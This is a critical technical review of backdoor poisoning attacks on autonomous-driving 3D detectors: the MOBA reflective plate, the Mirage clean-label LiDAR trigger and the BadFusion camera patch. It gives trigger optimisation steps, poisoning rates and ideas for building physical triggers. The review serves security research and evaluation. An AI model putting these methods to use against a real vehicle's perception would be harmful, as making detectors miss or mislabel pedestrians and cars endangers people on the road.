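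Without the intensity model, the attack scored 10 points lower on VoxelNet and 37 points lower on the other two LiDAR detectors, so intensity seems to matter. An attacker may not need to model the optics, though, because a detector trained on random intensities might respond to plates of many materials, including paper. Chaturvedi and colleagues didn't try random values on the LiDAR-only detectors, and they reported no test of paper plates on a detector trained that way.

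Leaving out distance scaling had a smaller effect, a drop of 5 to 14 points. Chaturvedi and colleagues also split the results into close, medium and far range, without giving distances in metres. The full attack succeeded 100% of the time at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at far range. Without distance scaling, the figures were 69%, 30% and 69%, and without the intensity model they were 89%, 50% and 89%. All three versions worked equally well at close and far range and worst at medium range, which is strange because a distant plate returns the fewest LiDAR points. The samples may have been very small, or the table may contain an error, so these figures don't establish the range at which the plate works.

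The plate's performance in bad weather is also uncertain. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that titanium dioxide repels water, so it reflects as well wet as dry, but their calculation assumes that water covers almost none of the surface. They don't report separate results for rain.

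## Mirage: a LiDAR attack that leaves the annotations intact

Parsons and Li designed Mirage to leave no errors in the annotations, whereas deleting or shrinking boxes leaves errors that a careful reviewer could find. The attacker adds a cluster of points to a few cars in the training scans and leaves their correct boxes unchanged. After training, the same cluster on a pedestrian or cyclist should make the detector report a car. Software that mistakes a pedestrian for a parked car may not allow for the pedestrian stepping into the road.

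### The case for a clean-label attacker

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a victim who pools training data from many independent sources, so each supplier controls a small part of it. With LiDAR, the attacker might not even have to supply data, only to leave or drive an object where a developer's vehicle will record it, before any checks on the dataset begin.

The amount of exposure needed is fairly realistic. The Waymo Open Dataset has 158,361 training scans, according to *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022). Poisoning 0.5% of them would take about 800 scans, or 80 seconds of recording at ten scans a second. A company with a hundred times as much data would have to record the object for more than two hours to reach the same rate, and would probably discard many near-identical scans.

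In clean-label poisoning, though, a car with a strange object on it is still obviously a car, so the model can label it correctly without learning anything about the object. Zeng and colleagues found that an arbitrary trigger on correctly labelled images works only if the attacker poisons most of the target class, for example 70% of it on CIFAR-10. They avoided this by first optimising the trigger on a surrogate model until it was strong evidence for the target class. With 25 poisoned pictures of birds, 0.5% of that class, the victim's model classified 97% of triggered test images from other classes as birds. With an arbitrary patch on the same number of pictures, the figure was 2.6%.

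Align had already brought clean annotations to camera detectors. Mirage adapts the Narcissus method to LiDAR.

### Building and planting the trigger

1. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on nuScenes, a public set of street scenes, tunes it on cars from KITTI and then freezes its weights.
2. The attacker scatters 250 points at random inside a ball with a radius of 1 metre.
3. The attacker inserts the ball into KITTI scans and moves its points until the surrogate confidently reports a car there.
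4. The attacker adds the finished cluster to cars in 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5%) and leaves the annotations alone.
5. The victim trains a detector on all the frames. In the experiment, the victim starts from a publicly available PointPillars model and trains it for about 40 more passes through the data.
6. The attacker puts the cluster on a pedestrian or cyclist.

The third step solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{den}}\Big],$$

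where θ holds the positions of the 250 points, $x$ is a scan, and the three terms score the surrogate's output after the attacker has added the points to $x$. The attacker considers only the surrogate's proposed boxes within 1.5 metres of the trigger.

- The classification term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ penalises low confidence in "car" for the proposal nearest the trigger. It uses cross-entropy, −log $p$, so a confidence of 0.1 costs 2.30 and a confidence of 0.9 costs 0.11.
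- The placement term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ pulls the centre of the predicted box towards the centre of the trigger.
- The density term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{den}}$ rewards having several proposals near the trigger, so that the result doesn't depend on a single fragile one.

The surrogate, 3DSSD, works on individual points, so the attacker can compute directly how moving a point changes the output, without the approximation that PIXOR's grid required. The search makes 24 passes over 600 scans and changes the points' positions but not their intensities.

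Parsons and Li call the attack black-box because the attacker never sees the victim's detector. But the 600 scans come from the victim's own training set and include all 16 that the attacker later poisons. Someone leaving an object by the roadside wouldn't have these scans, since the vehicle hasn't recorded them yet. The attacker could use other public data instead, but the trigger might then work less well.

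Detectors often drop some points when they process a scan, so the attacker inserts four copies of each point, a few millimetres apart, for 1,000 points in total. The copies are probably unnecessary against PointPillars, which can hold 100 points in each of its 16-centimetre pillars. A ball 2 metres across covers about 120 pillars, so each pillar would receive roughly eight of the inserted points on average.

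### What Parsons and Li measured

The tests used 100 frames for each victim class, with one trigger per frame. An object counts as misclassified if the detector returns no box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5 and reports a car within 3 metres of the trigger's centre, excluding cars that are really there. If the detector returns neither a correct box nor such a car, the object counts as having disappeared. The total disruption rate is the sum of the misclassification and disappearance rates. Because the correct box has to be missing, the misclassification rate excludes the double labels that inflated BadDet's success.

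The table shows results when a box needs a confidence of only 0.1 to count. All figures are percentages. Clean mAP is an average over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and the last three columns are averages over the two victim classes. "Random sphere" is a control in which the points stay where they were first scattered.

| Detector (frames poisoned) | Trigger | Clean mAP | Pedestrian to car | Cyclist to car | Misclassification | Disappearance | Total disruption |
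|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (0.5) | Random sphere | 57.8 | 55.5 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 34.0 | 98.8 |
| | Mirage | 57.5 | 63.0 | 83.0 | 73.0 | 26.0 | 99.0 |
| SECOND (1.0) | Random sphere | 52.4 | 39.2 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 44.5 | 89.3 |
| | Mirage | 53.8 | 47.0 | 65.0 | 56.0 | 32.6 | 88.6 |

Mirage's main result is a 73% misclassification rate on PointPillars with 0.5% of the frames poisoned. The detector misclassified pedestrians as cars less often than it did cyclists. Parsons and Li attribute this to pedestrians returning fewer points, which gives the detector less data from which to predict a car.

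The attack did worse on SECOND than on PointPillars, even at twice the poisoning rate. The detectors' point encodings may explain part of the gap. PointPillars groups points into vertical columns, so the trigger's points mix with the pedestrian's at every height, while SECOND's voxels also divide the space by height. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* explains that voxel-based detectors usually average the points in each voxel and that their convolutions also use the pattern of occupied voxels. More of the pedestrian's outline should therefore survive in SECOND. This is only a guess, because Parsons and Li trained the detectors in separate runs with different poisoning rates and didn't vary the encoding by itself.

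Clean mAP on PointPillars fell by 6.1 points, from 63.6 to 57.5, a large loss for an attack that is supposed to go unnoticed. Parsons and Li argue that extra training may have caused much of the drop, since the baseline is the original public model. They point out that mAP fell almost as much (5.8 points) in the random-sphere control. But that detector was also poisoned, with random spheres, so we can't tell from it how much mAP would have fallen from extra training alone.

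### A random sphere does nearly as well

Optimising the trigger is the core of the method, but on PointPillars it raised misclassification by only 8 points, from 65% to 73%. If each figure is based on about 100 objects per class, the 95% confidence interval for this increase is about −1 to 17 points. On SECOND the increase was 11 points (interval about 2 to 21). The effect is probably real, at least on SECOND, but much smaller than the headline suggests.

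The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, and Parsons and Li used a single random seed. That variation could be large. In a separate comparison of trigger shapes, they poisoned 2% of the frames, four times the share used for the headline result, yet the optimised sphere's misclassification rate was 12 points lower, at 61%. The other settings were apparently the same. The 12-point gap is wider than Mirage's lead over the random sphere on either detector.

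The paper illustrates the value of optimisation with a pedestrian who disappears under a random sphere and becomes a car under the optimised one. The first picture isn't typical, because random spheres turned pedestrians into cars more often (55.5%) than they made them vanish (43.7%).

Random spheres also disrupted detection as thoroughly as optimised ones, at 99% on PointPillars and 89% on SECOND. Parsons and Li acknowledge this and claim only that the optimisation turns plain disappearances into false cars, which the table supports. They also argue that losing a pedestrian is dangerous whether or not a car appears in their place. That is true, but if the added points would hide a pedestrian from any detector, the attacker doesn't need to poison anything.

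### Backdoor or adversarial object?

Parsons and Li ran the attack on PointPillars with 320 combinations of eight poisoning rates, ten radii and four point densities. The poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% (about three frames) to 12% (about 390). Total disruption was above 80% in most combinations and varied much less with the poisoning rate than misclassification did. If the number of poisoned frames makes little difference, most of the disruption probably comes from the points themselves and not from anything the detector learned.

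The effect depends on how the added points are arranged. Total disruption was 97% with the sphere, but 44% when Parsons and Li spread the same number of points over a box with the proportions of a car. The sphere packs its points much more densely around the victim.

Misclassification did rise with the poisoning rate, peaking at 83% and levelling off at poisoning rates of 5% to 10%. This is the best evidence in the paper for a learned backdoor. But the sweep didn't include a poisoning rate of zero, so it's unclear how much of the 73% was learned.

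Parsons and Li don't report the obvious control, which is to test the same trigger on an unpoisoned detector. They describe the random sphere as the fair baseline because it separates the effect of optimisation from the mere presence of extra points, but it does so only among poisoned detectors. Both rows in the table come from detectors whose training data contained the trigger used in the test, so neither shows how an unpoisoned detector would respond. Zeng and colleagues do include an unpoisoned model, and the attack success rate on it is below 0.5% for all three of their datasets.

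The omission matters more than usual because the attacker optimises the cluster to fool a clean 3DSSD, so it is an adversarial object even without poisoning of the victim's data. How well the cluster transfers to PointPillars and SECOND is unknown.

Earlier experiments suggest that it might transfer quite well. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues inserted the points of partly hidden cars 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle. When they inserted more than 60 points, unpoisoned PointPillars and two other detectors reported a car there over 80% of the time. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reproduced the attack with 10 to 200 points and also found high success rates close in front of the vehicle. Hiding a real object doesn't require poisoning either. In *Physically Realizable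 Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), the attacker shapes an object for a car's roof so that an ordinary detector misses the car.

The random sphere result is harder to interpret. In Sun and colleagues' tests, points inserted without any design mostly failed to make PointPillars detect a car, which suggests that Mirage's detector learned its response to random spheres from the 16 poisoned frames. But in the Narcissus experiments, the model learned almost nothing from an arbitrary trigger on 0.5% of the target class. If LiDAR detectors behave similarly, the poison can't explain a 65% success rate. Both comparisons are loose, because the sphere puts a thousand points around a pedestrian, far more than Sun and colleagues inserted, and covers much more of the input than a patch in the corner of a picture.

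The missing test would have taken little work. Parsons and Li started from a public PointPillars model that had not been trained on the trigger, so they could have run it on the same triggered frames. Giving that model the same extra training on clean data first would be better, because it would also show how much of the 6.1-point loss in clean mAP came from the poison.

### How loose the success criteria are

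The detector may have missed some of the disrupted objects even without the trigger. The rule for choosing test objects, as Parsons and Li describe it, doesn't exclude pedestrians that the detector already misses, and LiDAR detectors miss many pedestrians. Sun and colleagues tested only on cars because accuracy on pedestrians and cyclists was "not yet satisfactory".

A pedestrian can also count as lost while the detector still reports them. If the annotated box is 0.8 metres long and the predicted box is the same size but 0.3 metres further forward, the boxes share 0.5 metres of a combined 1.1, and the IoU is 0.45, which is below the threshold. Extra points all around a person could easily shift or stretch the box by that much.

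The 3-metre radius for counting a false car seems to have mattered little in practice, although a car whose centre is 3 metres away need not overlap the pedestrian. In the comparison of shapes, the trigger's centre lay inside the predicted car at least half the time. The confidence threshold of 0.1, far below BadDet's 0.5, is a bigger concern. When Parsons and Li raised it, some of the misclassifications became disappearances because the false cars no longer counted. Software that ignores weak detections would therefore report false cars at a lower rate than the headline figure, though it would still miss the pedestrian.

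The headline result comes from one of the more favourable settings. The median misclassification rate across all settings with the highest point density was 30%. Misclassification was low for every radius up to 0.9 metres and rose sharply at 1.0. A ball with a radius of 1 metre is 2 metres across, wider than most cars, so the jump may be partly due to the trigger reaching the size of a car.

### Could anyone build the trigger?

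Parsons and Li made no physical trigger and present Mirage as a proof of feasibility in simulation. They argue that working digitally lets them study the weakness in training without the complications of building and recording an object. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lend this approach some support in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, noting that differences in hardware and set-up make physical LiDAR attacks hard to reproduce. But they also note that many digital attacks can't be carried out physically, and Chaturvedi and colleagues say digital triggers fail because they ignore how real materials reflect.

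Parsons and Li propose using small pieces of road-sign reflective sheeting, mounted on a frame. The sheeting returns so much light that it saturates KITTI's sensor, and road signs already produce saturated points throughout the dataset, so an attacker wouldn't need to match a precise reflectance. The frame's struts would be a few millimetres thick, thin enough for most laser beams to miss, and coated to absorb infrared light. The sensor would then record almost nothing of the structure except the reflectors.

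This is plausible for the brightness of the points but leaves their number and position largely unexplained. With the sensor spacing used earlier for Zhang and colleagues' roof-mounted ball, even a solid ball 2 metres across would return only about 320 points at 20 metres and 80 at 40 metres, whereas Mirage's trigger has 1,000 at any distance. A sensor also couldn't record four copies of a point a few millimetres apart, because neighbouring beams are about 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres. But the copies aren't essential, since median misclassification over the settings fell only from 30% to 27% without them.

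The trigger's position on the object is also a problem. Parsons and Li describe setting the ball on the ground and turning it to match the object's heading, but they don't mention shifting it sideways. If the ball is centred on the object, many of its points lie inside the bodywork of a car, where the laser can't reach, and it surrounds a pedestrian completely. The optimisation also doesn't strictly confine the points to the original ball, because Parsons and Li found that a hard limit made the trigger less effective.

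Someone would therefore have to walk down the street inside a 2-metre-wide frame carrying up to 250 reflectors. The coating might hide the frame from the LiDAR, but cameras and passers-by would see it, as they would when a car carries it past the recording vehicle. An annotator who checks the camera images might well ask what it is, even if every label is correct.

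## BadFusion: a camera trigger against a camera-LiDAR detector

The LiDAR attacks described so far all need a trigger that shows up in the LiDAR data, such as a roof bag or a coated plate. If the detector also uses camera images, the attacker may not need a LiDAR trigger. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a 15 × 15 pixel patch on cars in the training images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. The trained detector then got the 3D box wrong for cars with the patch.

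### How one network combines the two sensors

A camera records colour and fine texture, which LiDAR misses, but it doesn't measure distance. In feature-level fusion, one network combines features from both sensors before it decides what is in the scene. Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel (2019), in *MVX-Net*, extended VoxelNet in this way:

1. An image network taken from a camera detector turns the photograph into a grid of features. Each feature is a list of 512 numbers that describes one part of the picture.
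2. The software works out where each LiDAR point would appear in the photograph.
3. It looks up the image feature at that position, compresses it to 16 numbers and attaches it to the point. The point already has seven numbers of its own (three coordinates, the strength of the reflection and the offset from the centre of its voxel's points).
4. VoxelNet processes the extended points and predicts 3D boxes.

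The second step is ordinary perspective. For a point $x$ metres to the right of the camera, $y$ metres below it and $z$ metres ahead, the position in the photograph is

$$u=f\,\frac{x}{z}+c_x,\qquad v=f\,\frac{y}{z}+c_y,$$

where $(c_x,c_y)$ is the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f=700$, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead lands 70 pixels to the right of the centre. The real calculation also corrects for the distance and angle between the two sensors.

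Camera features raised average precision on KITTI cars of medium difficulty from 65.7, for Sindagi and colleagues' own version of VoxelNet, to 73.3, for MVX-Net.

BadFusion's other two target detectors handle the third step differently. Focals Conv-F, from *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), shrinks the image features to a quarter of the photograph's resolution and adds them to the LiDAR features. It does this twice, the second time only for features that the network rates as important. A projected point usually falls between positions on the feature grid, so the detector in *EPNet* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) blends the features of the neighbouring positions. It then multiplies the result by a learned weight between 0 and 1, which can reduce the camera's influence where the image is poor.

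### Why an ordinary image trigger gets weaker

All three detectors use a camera feature only where a LiDAR point lands. According to *3dDepthNet* (2020), LiDAR provides a distance for about 17,000 pixels of a 1216 × 352 KITTI image, or 4%. At that density, only about nine of the 225 pixels in a 15 × 15 trigger would reach the part of the network that predicts 3D boxes. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this problem trigger sparsity.

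The second problem, trigger inconsistency, is that the LiDAR points fall on different parts of the patch in each frame. If they landed at random on 9 of the patch's 225 pixels, two frames would share an average of 9 × 9 / 225 = 0.36 pixels, so usually none. A chessboard might contribute six white pixels and three black ones in one frame and the reverse in the next. During training, the detector sees a different fragment of the trigger each time and may not link the fragments to the false label.

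Counting pixels is a simplification, because the image network mixes neighbouring pixels before any LiDAR point picks up a feature. The patch can therefore affect the feature of a point just beside it. In Sindagi and colleagues' original MVX-Net design, the feature grid has one position for every 16 × 16 pixels, so the whole patch is smaller than one grid cell. Chaturvedi and colleagues used a different image network for MVX-Net, but it also mixes pixels. Sparsity and inconsistency are probably problems for the attacker, though less severe than they look from the pixel count alone.

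### A plain patch in the right place

BadFusion's trigger has a single colour, or nearly so. Whichever pixels the LiDAR points hit, the detector gets much the same information.

The attacker places the patch where the LiDAR points on the car are densest. To find this spot in a training image, the attacker projects the car's points onto the image and slides a 15 × 15 pixel window over them to find the position that contains the most points. Usually 25 to 35 of the patch's 225 pixels have a LiDAR point, about three to four times as many as in the example above, although the number ranges from 0 to 60. Some of this gain comes from putting the patch on a car rather than in the sky. *In Defense of Classical Image Processing* (2018) reports that KITTI's LiDAR points cover only the lower two thirds of the image, where 5–7% of pixels have one. At that density, 11 to 16 of the patch's pixels would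 have a point.

When activating the backdoor, the attacker doesn't have the victim's LiDAR data. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore trained a separate Faster R-CNN to find the densest spot from the photograph alone, using the results of the window search as training labels. With this predictor, the attack's success rate was only 1.2 to 1.9 points lower than with the LiDAR data.

The attacker edits images and annotations in part of the training set but doesn't control training or know the victim's architecture. They also need the LiDAR scans paired with the training images.

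### Shrinking a box, or moving it

In the main version of the attack, the attacker shrinks the annotated 3D box of each patched car by 75%. Chaturvedi and colleagues also wanted to make cars disappear, but they did this by moving the boxes. They argue that deleting a box doesn't work well because a missing box contributes nothing to the training loss.

This isn't quite right for a detector like VoxelNet, which learns to treat an unannotated car as background. Deleting boxes also worked in the roof-object attack by Zhang and colleagues, and later in MOBA, which has the same lead author as BadFusion. Moving a box far enough has the same effect on the anchors around the car, because they no longer overlap an annotated box. It also trains the anchors at the new position to predict a car.

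The attacker doubles or halves the box's sideways and forward coordinates. A car 3 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead gets a box at (6, 40) or (1.5, 10). Both positions lie in the same direction from the camera as the real car, so a detector that learned the false label exactly would report the car at twice or half its distance. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the box usually disappeared instead. A plausible reason is that the LiDAR data contain no car at the false position.

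### Results on three detectors

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the detectors on KITTI with 15% of the data poisoned. For comparison, they adapted three older image attacks to the same task, with the same patch size and poisoning rate: BadDet, OptimizedTrigger (a method from image classification that computes the trigger's pixels), and the untargeted attack by Luo and colleagues. The table shows the results for shrinking boxes, in percent.

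| Detector | Attack | Attack success rate | Clean mAP | mAP on triggered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | None | – | 93.75 | – |
| | BadDet | 39.32 | 36.14 | 48.21 |
| | Untargeted attack | 46.74 | 64.98 | 37.57 |
| | OptimizedTrigger | 49.49 | 18.90 | 21.12 |
| | BadFusion | 95.28 | 88.65 | 3.05 |
| | BadFusion with LiDAR data | 96.74 | 88.65 | 1.61 |
| Focals Conv-F | None | – | 94.83 | – |
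| | BadDet | 6.91 | 96.36 | 94.56 |
| | Untargeted attack | 7.89 | 93.76 | 93.23 |
| | OptimizedTrigger | 5.45 | 94.74 | 95.02 |
| | BadFusion | 90.54 | 95.13 | 28.00 |
| | BadFusion with LiDAR data | 91.72 | 95.13 | 23.11 |
| EPNet | None | – | 94.38 | – |
| | BadDet | 5.93 | 94.54 | 93.76 |
| | Untargeted attack | 92.03 | 95.26 | 12.90 |
| | OptimizedTrigger | 95.45 | 95.41 | 6.87 |
| | BadFusion | 92.44 | 95.65 | 8.30 |
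| | BadFusion with LiDAR data | 94.30 | 95.65 | 6.45 |

(The paper's text gives BadFusion's success rate on EPNet as 94.30%, but in its table that is the figure for an attacker with LiDAR data.)

The evidence for BadFusion is clearest on Focals Conv-F, where the older triggers had almost no effect. BadFusion succeeded 90.54% of the time without lowering clean mAP.

On MVX-Net, the older attacks' success rates of 39% to 49% don't show a working backdoor, because the poisoned detectors were already bad at detecting cars in clean data. With BadDet, mAP was higher on triggered data than on clean data. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain that these detectors had learned to predict boxes that were too small whether or not the trigger was present. The untargeted attack may have partly worked, since its trigger lowered mAP by a further 27 points, but a clean mAP of 65 would reveal the poisoning. BadFusion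 lowered MVX-Net's clean mAP by five points.

On EPNet, BadFusion had no advantage over two of the older attacks. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this to the way EPNet blends neighbouring image features, which lets parts of the trigger without a matching LiDAR point influence nearby points. But this blending should also have helped BadDet's trigger, which succeeded only 5.93% of the time. Some property of the triggers must also matter, perhaps how strongly they stand out from the car.

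As in MOBA, the success rate could mean either the share of boxes that shrink or the average reduction in size. Cutting each side of a box by 75% removes 98.4% of its volume, so the reported rates are possible under either reading. The mAP figures are easier to interpret, and they fell by 67 to 87 points when BadFusion's trigger appeared.

It is also unclear what the 15% refers to. Raising the poisoning rate from 15% to 20% added 800 samples, which implies 16,000 samples, but the training set has only 3,712 frames, so the rate is probably a percentage of cars. Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned only cars of easy or medium difficulty, so more than 15% of the clearly visible cars must have been poisoned. That could help explain why MVX-Net learned to shrink every box when it failed to pick up the older triggers.

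### Which part of the method matters

BadFusion differs from the older attacks in its trigger's colour and position, and in how it selects samples to poison. Chaturvedi and colleagues chose samples so that the number of trigger pixels with a LiDAR point followed a bell curve. When they used a right-skewed distribution instead, attack success on MVX-Net fell from 95% to 61% and clean mAP fell from 89 to 40. With a left-skewed distribution, success was 87% and clean mAP was 92.

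In a right-skewed distribution, most samples have a low count. The detector then trains on many shrunken boxes with little trace of a trigger, and may learn to shrink boxes in general. The resulting drop in clean mAP looks much like the drop from the older attacks on MVX-Net, so part of BadFusion's lead on that model may come from choosing better samples.

Colour seems to matter less than the rest of the method. With an "almost solid" patch, similar to an emoji sticker, BadFusion succeeded 80% of the time on MVX-Net, and clean mAP was 90. The older attacks still failed with this kind of patch, with success rates of 37% to 45% and clean mAP of 30 to 35. No experiment separates the effect of position from that of sample selection. One way to do so would be to put the plain patch in a random place on the same cars.

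### Larger triggers and disappearing cars

Chaturvedi and colleagues changed the patch size in both training and testing on MVX-Net and found that larger patches were harder to learn, even though they cover more LiDAR points.

| Patch size (pixels) | Poisoning rate (%) | Clean mAP | mAP on triggered data | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 88.65 | 3.05 | 95.28 |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 84.25 | 5.69 | 91.52 |
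| 20 × 20 | 15 | 93.17 | 45.34 | 62.44 |
| 20 × 20 | 20 | 89.09 | 47.23 | 84.03 |

BadFusion suggests that the larger patch is less consistent, because the number of its pixels with a LiDAR point usually ranges from 38 to 55, compared with 25 to 35 for the smaller patch. But the larger patch also has more such pixels on average, so the spread relative to the middle of each range is almost the same, at ±18% and ±17%. The difference in results could come from which samples were poisoned or from chance variation between training runs, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

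When training used the 15-pixel patch and only the test patch's size varied, larger patches did make the shrinking attack stronger. The next table also shows the two disappearance attacks. Each cell gives the success rate followed by mAP on triggered data.

| Patch size in the test | Shrinking | Disappearance, boxes moved farther away | Disappearance, boxes moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 90.06 / 14.00 | 92.61 / 22.29 | 95.96 / 44.53 |
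| 15 × 15 | 95.28 / 3.05 | 89.93 / 6.95 | 94.74 / 19.03 |
| 20 × 20 | 96.74 / 1.17 | 89.32 / 2.81 | 93.89 / 11.37 |
| 30 × 30 | 97.38 / 0.30 | 88.57 / 0.67 | 92.91 / 3.39 |
| 50 × 40 | 97.72 / 0.14 | 87.38 / 0.15 | 91.42 / 0.77 |

The disappearance figures are hard to reconcile with the mAP figures. As the patch gets larger, mAP falls towards zero, but fewer cars reportedly vanish. With the smallest patch and boxes moved closer, 96% of cars reportedly vanish, yet mAP is still 44.5. A detector that finds only 4% of cars can't score that high. The success rate may ignore low-confidence boxes that still count towards mAP. With large patches, the detector may also report some cars at the false distance, which lowers mAP but doesn't count as a disappearance. The low mAP with larger patches shows that the trigger disrupts detection, but it's less clear how often cars vanish.

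### From a pasted patch to a sticker on a car

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested only on cars that the unpoisoned model detected accurately and that KITTI rates as easy, meaning they are large in the image and mostly unobstructed. This keeps ordinary misses out of the success rate, but it also excludes distant and partly hidden cars, where fewer LiDAR points would land on the patch. They acknowledge that the attack can fail with too few points. If the patch lies where two cars' boxes overlap, it can shrink or remove the wrong car's box.

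They pasted all the triggers in digitally. In practice, the attacker would put a sticker on a vehicle, and with the focal length used above, a patch 15 pixels wide on a car 20 metres away corresponds to a sticker 43 centimetres wide. Such a sticker would be easy to see, although the paper describes small camera triggers as nearly imperceptible. The change in apparent size as the victim approaches may not matter much for the shrinking attack, since the same sticker would be 10 pixels wide at 30 metres and 30 pixels wide at 10 metres, both within the range that worked. Its position is a bigger problem. The predictor picks a new spot in every test image, but a sticker stays where it is, and the densest area may shift as the viewing angle changes. (In MOBA's tests on real recordings, Chaturvedi and colleagues reran BadFusion with a different trigger and added LiDAR points, and it succeeded 63%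 of the time.)

The three detectors date from 2019 to 2022, but their basic design is still in use. *DecoratingFusion* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also attaches image features to LiDAR points, then combines data from the two sensors again at a later stage.

Other detectors keep the camera features that lack a LiDAR point. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *BEVFusion* that attaching features to points uses less than 5% of the camera features with a typical 32-beam sensor. Their detector instead estimates how far away each part of the image might be and spreads its feature along the line of sight, over 118 possible distances. With six cameras, this produces about two million feature points per frame, which the detector combines with the LiDAR features on a top-down map of the scene. *CoreNet* (2025) uses both approaches. In such detectors, the whole trigger can reach the fusion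 stage, so an ordinary image trigger might work without BadFusion's careful placement. But the detector could also learn to rely on the LiDAR data when the two sensors disagree. Chaturvedi and colleagues didn't test a detector of this type.

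## Whether fusing sensors raises the attacker's cost

BadFusion presents a backdoor attack that gets past methods for fusing camera and LiDAR data, although Chaturvedi and colleagues write in the paper that such methods "inherently provide a strong defense against backdoor attacks". Intuitively, fusion should protect because the two sensors work on different physical principles and should rarely fail together. For example, glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect a laser. An attacker should therefore have to deceive both sensors. If the attacker deceives only one, a network trained on both should give that sensor less weight because it contradicts the other.

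This is reasonable for faults that arise after training, but a backdoor attacker interferes with training, when the network learns how much weight to give each sensor.

### What kept the older triggers out

The best evidence that fusion protects a model is that three image triggers not adapted to fusion succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time on Focals Conv-F. On EPNet, two of the three succeeded 92% to 95% of the time, so the protection depends on the fusion design.

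If trigger sparsity explains the failures, they happened because the network lost most of the trigger during processing, not because the LiDAR data overruled the camera. EPNet has a learned weight that can reduce the camera's influence, which is something like a mechanism for discounting a doubtful sensor, but it didn't stop those two attacks or BadFusion.

To get around the obstacle, BadFusion requires paired LiDAR scans to place its patch, but it worked at the same poisoning rate as the older attacks.

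Freezing part of the network didn't help either. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe MVX-Net's image network as frozen, meaning its weights didn't change during training. BadFusion still succeeded 95% of the time, so the later layers must have learned the backdoor from ordinary image features. A developer who freezes a trustworthy image network is therefore still exposed to poisoned fusion data.

### One annotation for both sensors

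Each training sample for a fused detector consists of a camera image, a LiDAR scan and one list of 3D boxes. An attacker with a LiDAR trigger changes the scan and the boxes in some samples, and leaves the image alone. Training still minimises the total error over clean and poisoned samples, and nothing in that total rewards the network for agreeing with the clean image. A toy detector shows what can happen. Let $c$ and $l$ be 1 if the camera and LiDAR features look like a car and 0 if they don't, let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present, and let the detector's confidence be

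$$\sigma(2c+2l-1-wt),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

When both sensors show a car and there is no trigger, the confidence is σ(3), or 0.95. If a fault removes the LiDAR evidence, the confidence falls to σ(1), or 0.73, and the detector still reports the car, as fusion is meant to ensure. But if poisoned training raises $w$ to 6, the trigger lowers the confidence to σ(−3), or 0.05, even though both sensors still show the car clearly.

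A network can learn to discount a sensor that disagrees with the other if the training data show that sensor to be wrong in such cases. In the poisoned samples, the annotations always match the sensor with the trigger, so the network learns to trust that sensor instead.

The camera and LiDAR data may not conflict at all. When the trigger is a bag on a car's roof, both sensors correctly record the car and the bag. The error comes from how the network has learned to respond to that combination.

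### MOBA on a fused detector

MOBA tests whether an attacker must deceive every sensor. During training, its reflective plate appeared in the LiDAR data, but the camera images were clean. Even so, the box-shrinking attack succeeded slightly more often on the fusion model MVX-Net (95.91%) than on the three LiDAR-only detectors (90% to 94%).

The most useful comparison is with VoxelNet, which MVX-Net extends. The figures below are success rates in percent. The disappearance attack also used a 15% poisoning rate.

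| Attack | VoxelNet (LiDAR only) | MVX-Net (LiDAR and camera) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, 5% poisoned | 70 | 65 |
| Shrinking, 10% poisoned | 90 | 69 |
| Shrinking, 15% poisoned | 93.87 | 95.91 |
| Disappearance | 95.33 | 58.33 |

At 15% poisoning, adding the camera made no measurable difference to the shrinking attack. If the test had 49 cases, which would fit many of MOBA's percentages, the success rates with and without the camera differ by one case. But at 10% poisoning, the attack did 21 points worse on the fused detector, MVX-Net. With 49 cases for each detector, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly 5 to 36 points. Fusion may have forced the attacker to poison more data, though it is odd that success on MVX-Net barely rose between 5% and 10% and then jumped by 27 points at 15%. Repeated training runs would show whether the gap is real.

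The camera may have helped more against disappearance, where the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 58%. But Chaturvedi and colleagues also report that the trigger lowered MVX-Net's mAP by 99.77%, which could not have happened if the detector had still placed accurate boxes on the other 42% of cars. Perhaps the image features preserved some evidence of each car, but the detector got its size or position wrong. An inaccurate box might still make the following vehicle brake, so fusion could have a benefit that mAP doesn't capture.

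When MOBA reran BadFusion with an added LiDAR trigger, the attack succeeded only 63.26% of the time on MVX-Net. This is weak evidence about camera-only triggers, but it suggests that using both sensors doesn't automatically make an attack stronger. *When One Modality Rules Them All* reports a similar effect in image-generating diffusion models, where a backdoor planted in both text and images can come to depend mainly on one of them. Those models are too different from driving detectors for this to be more than an analogy.

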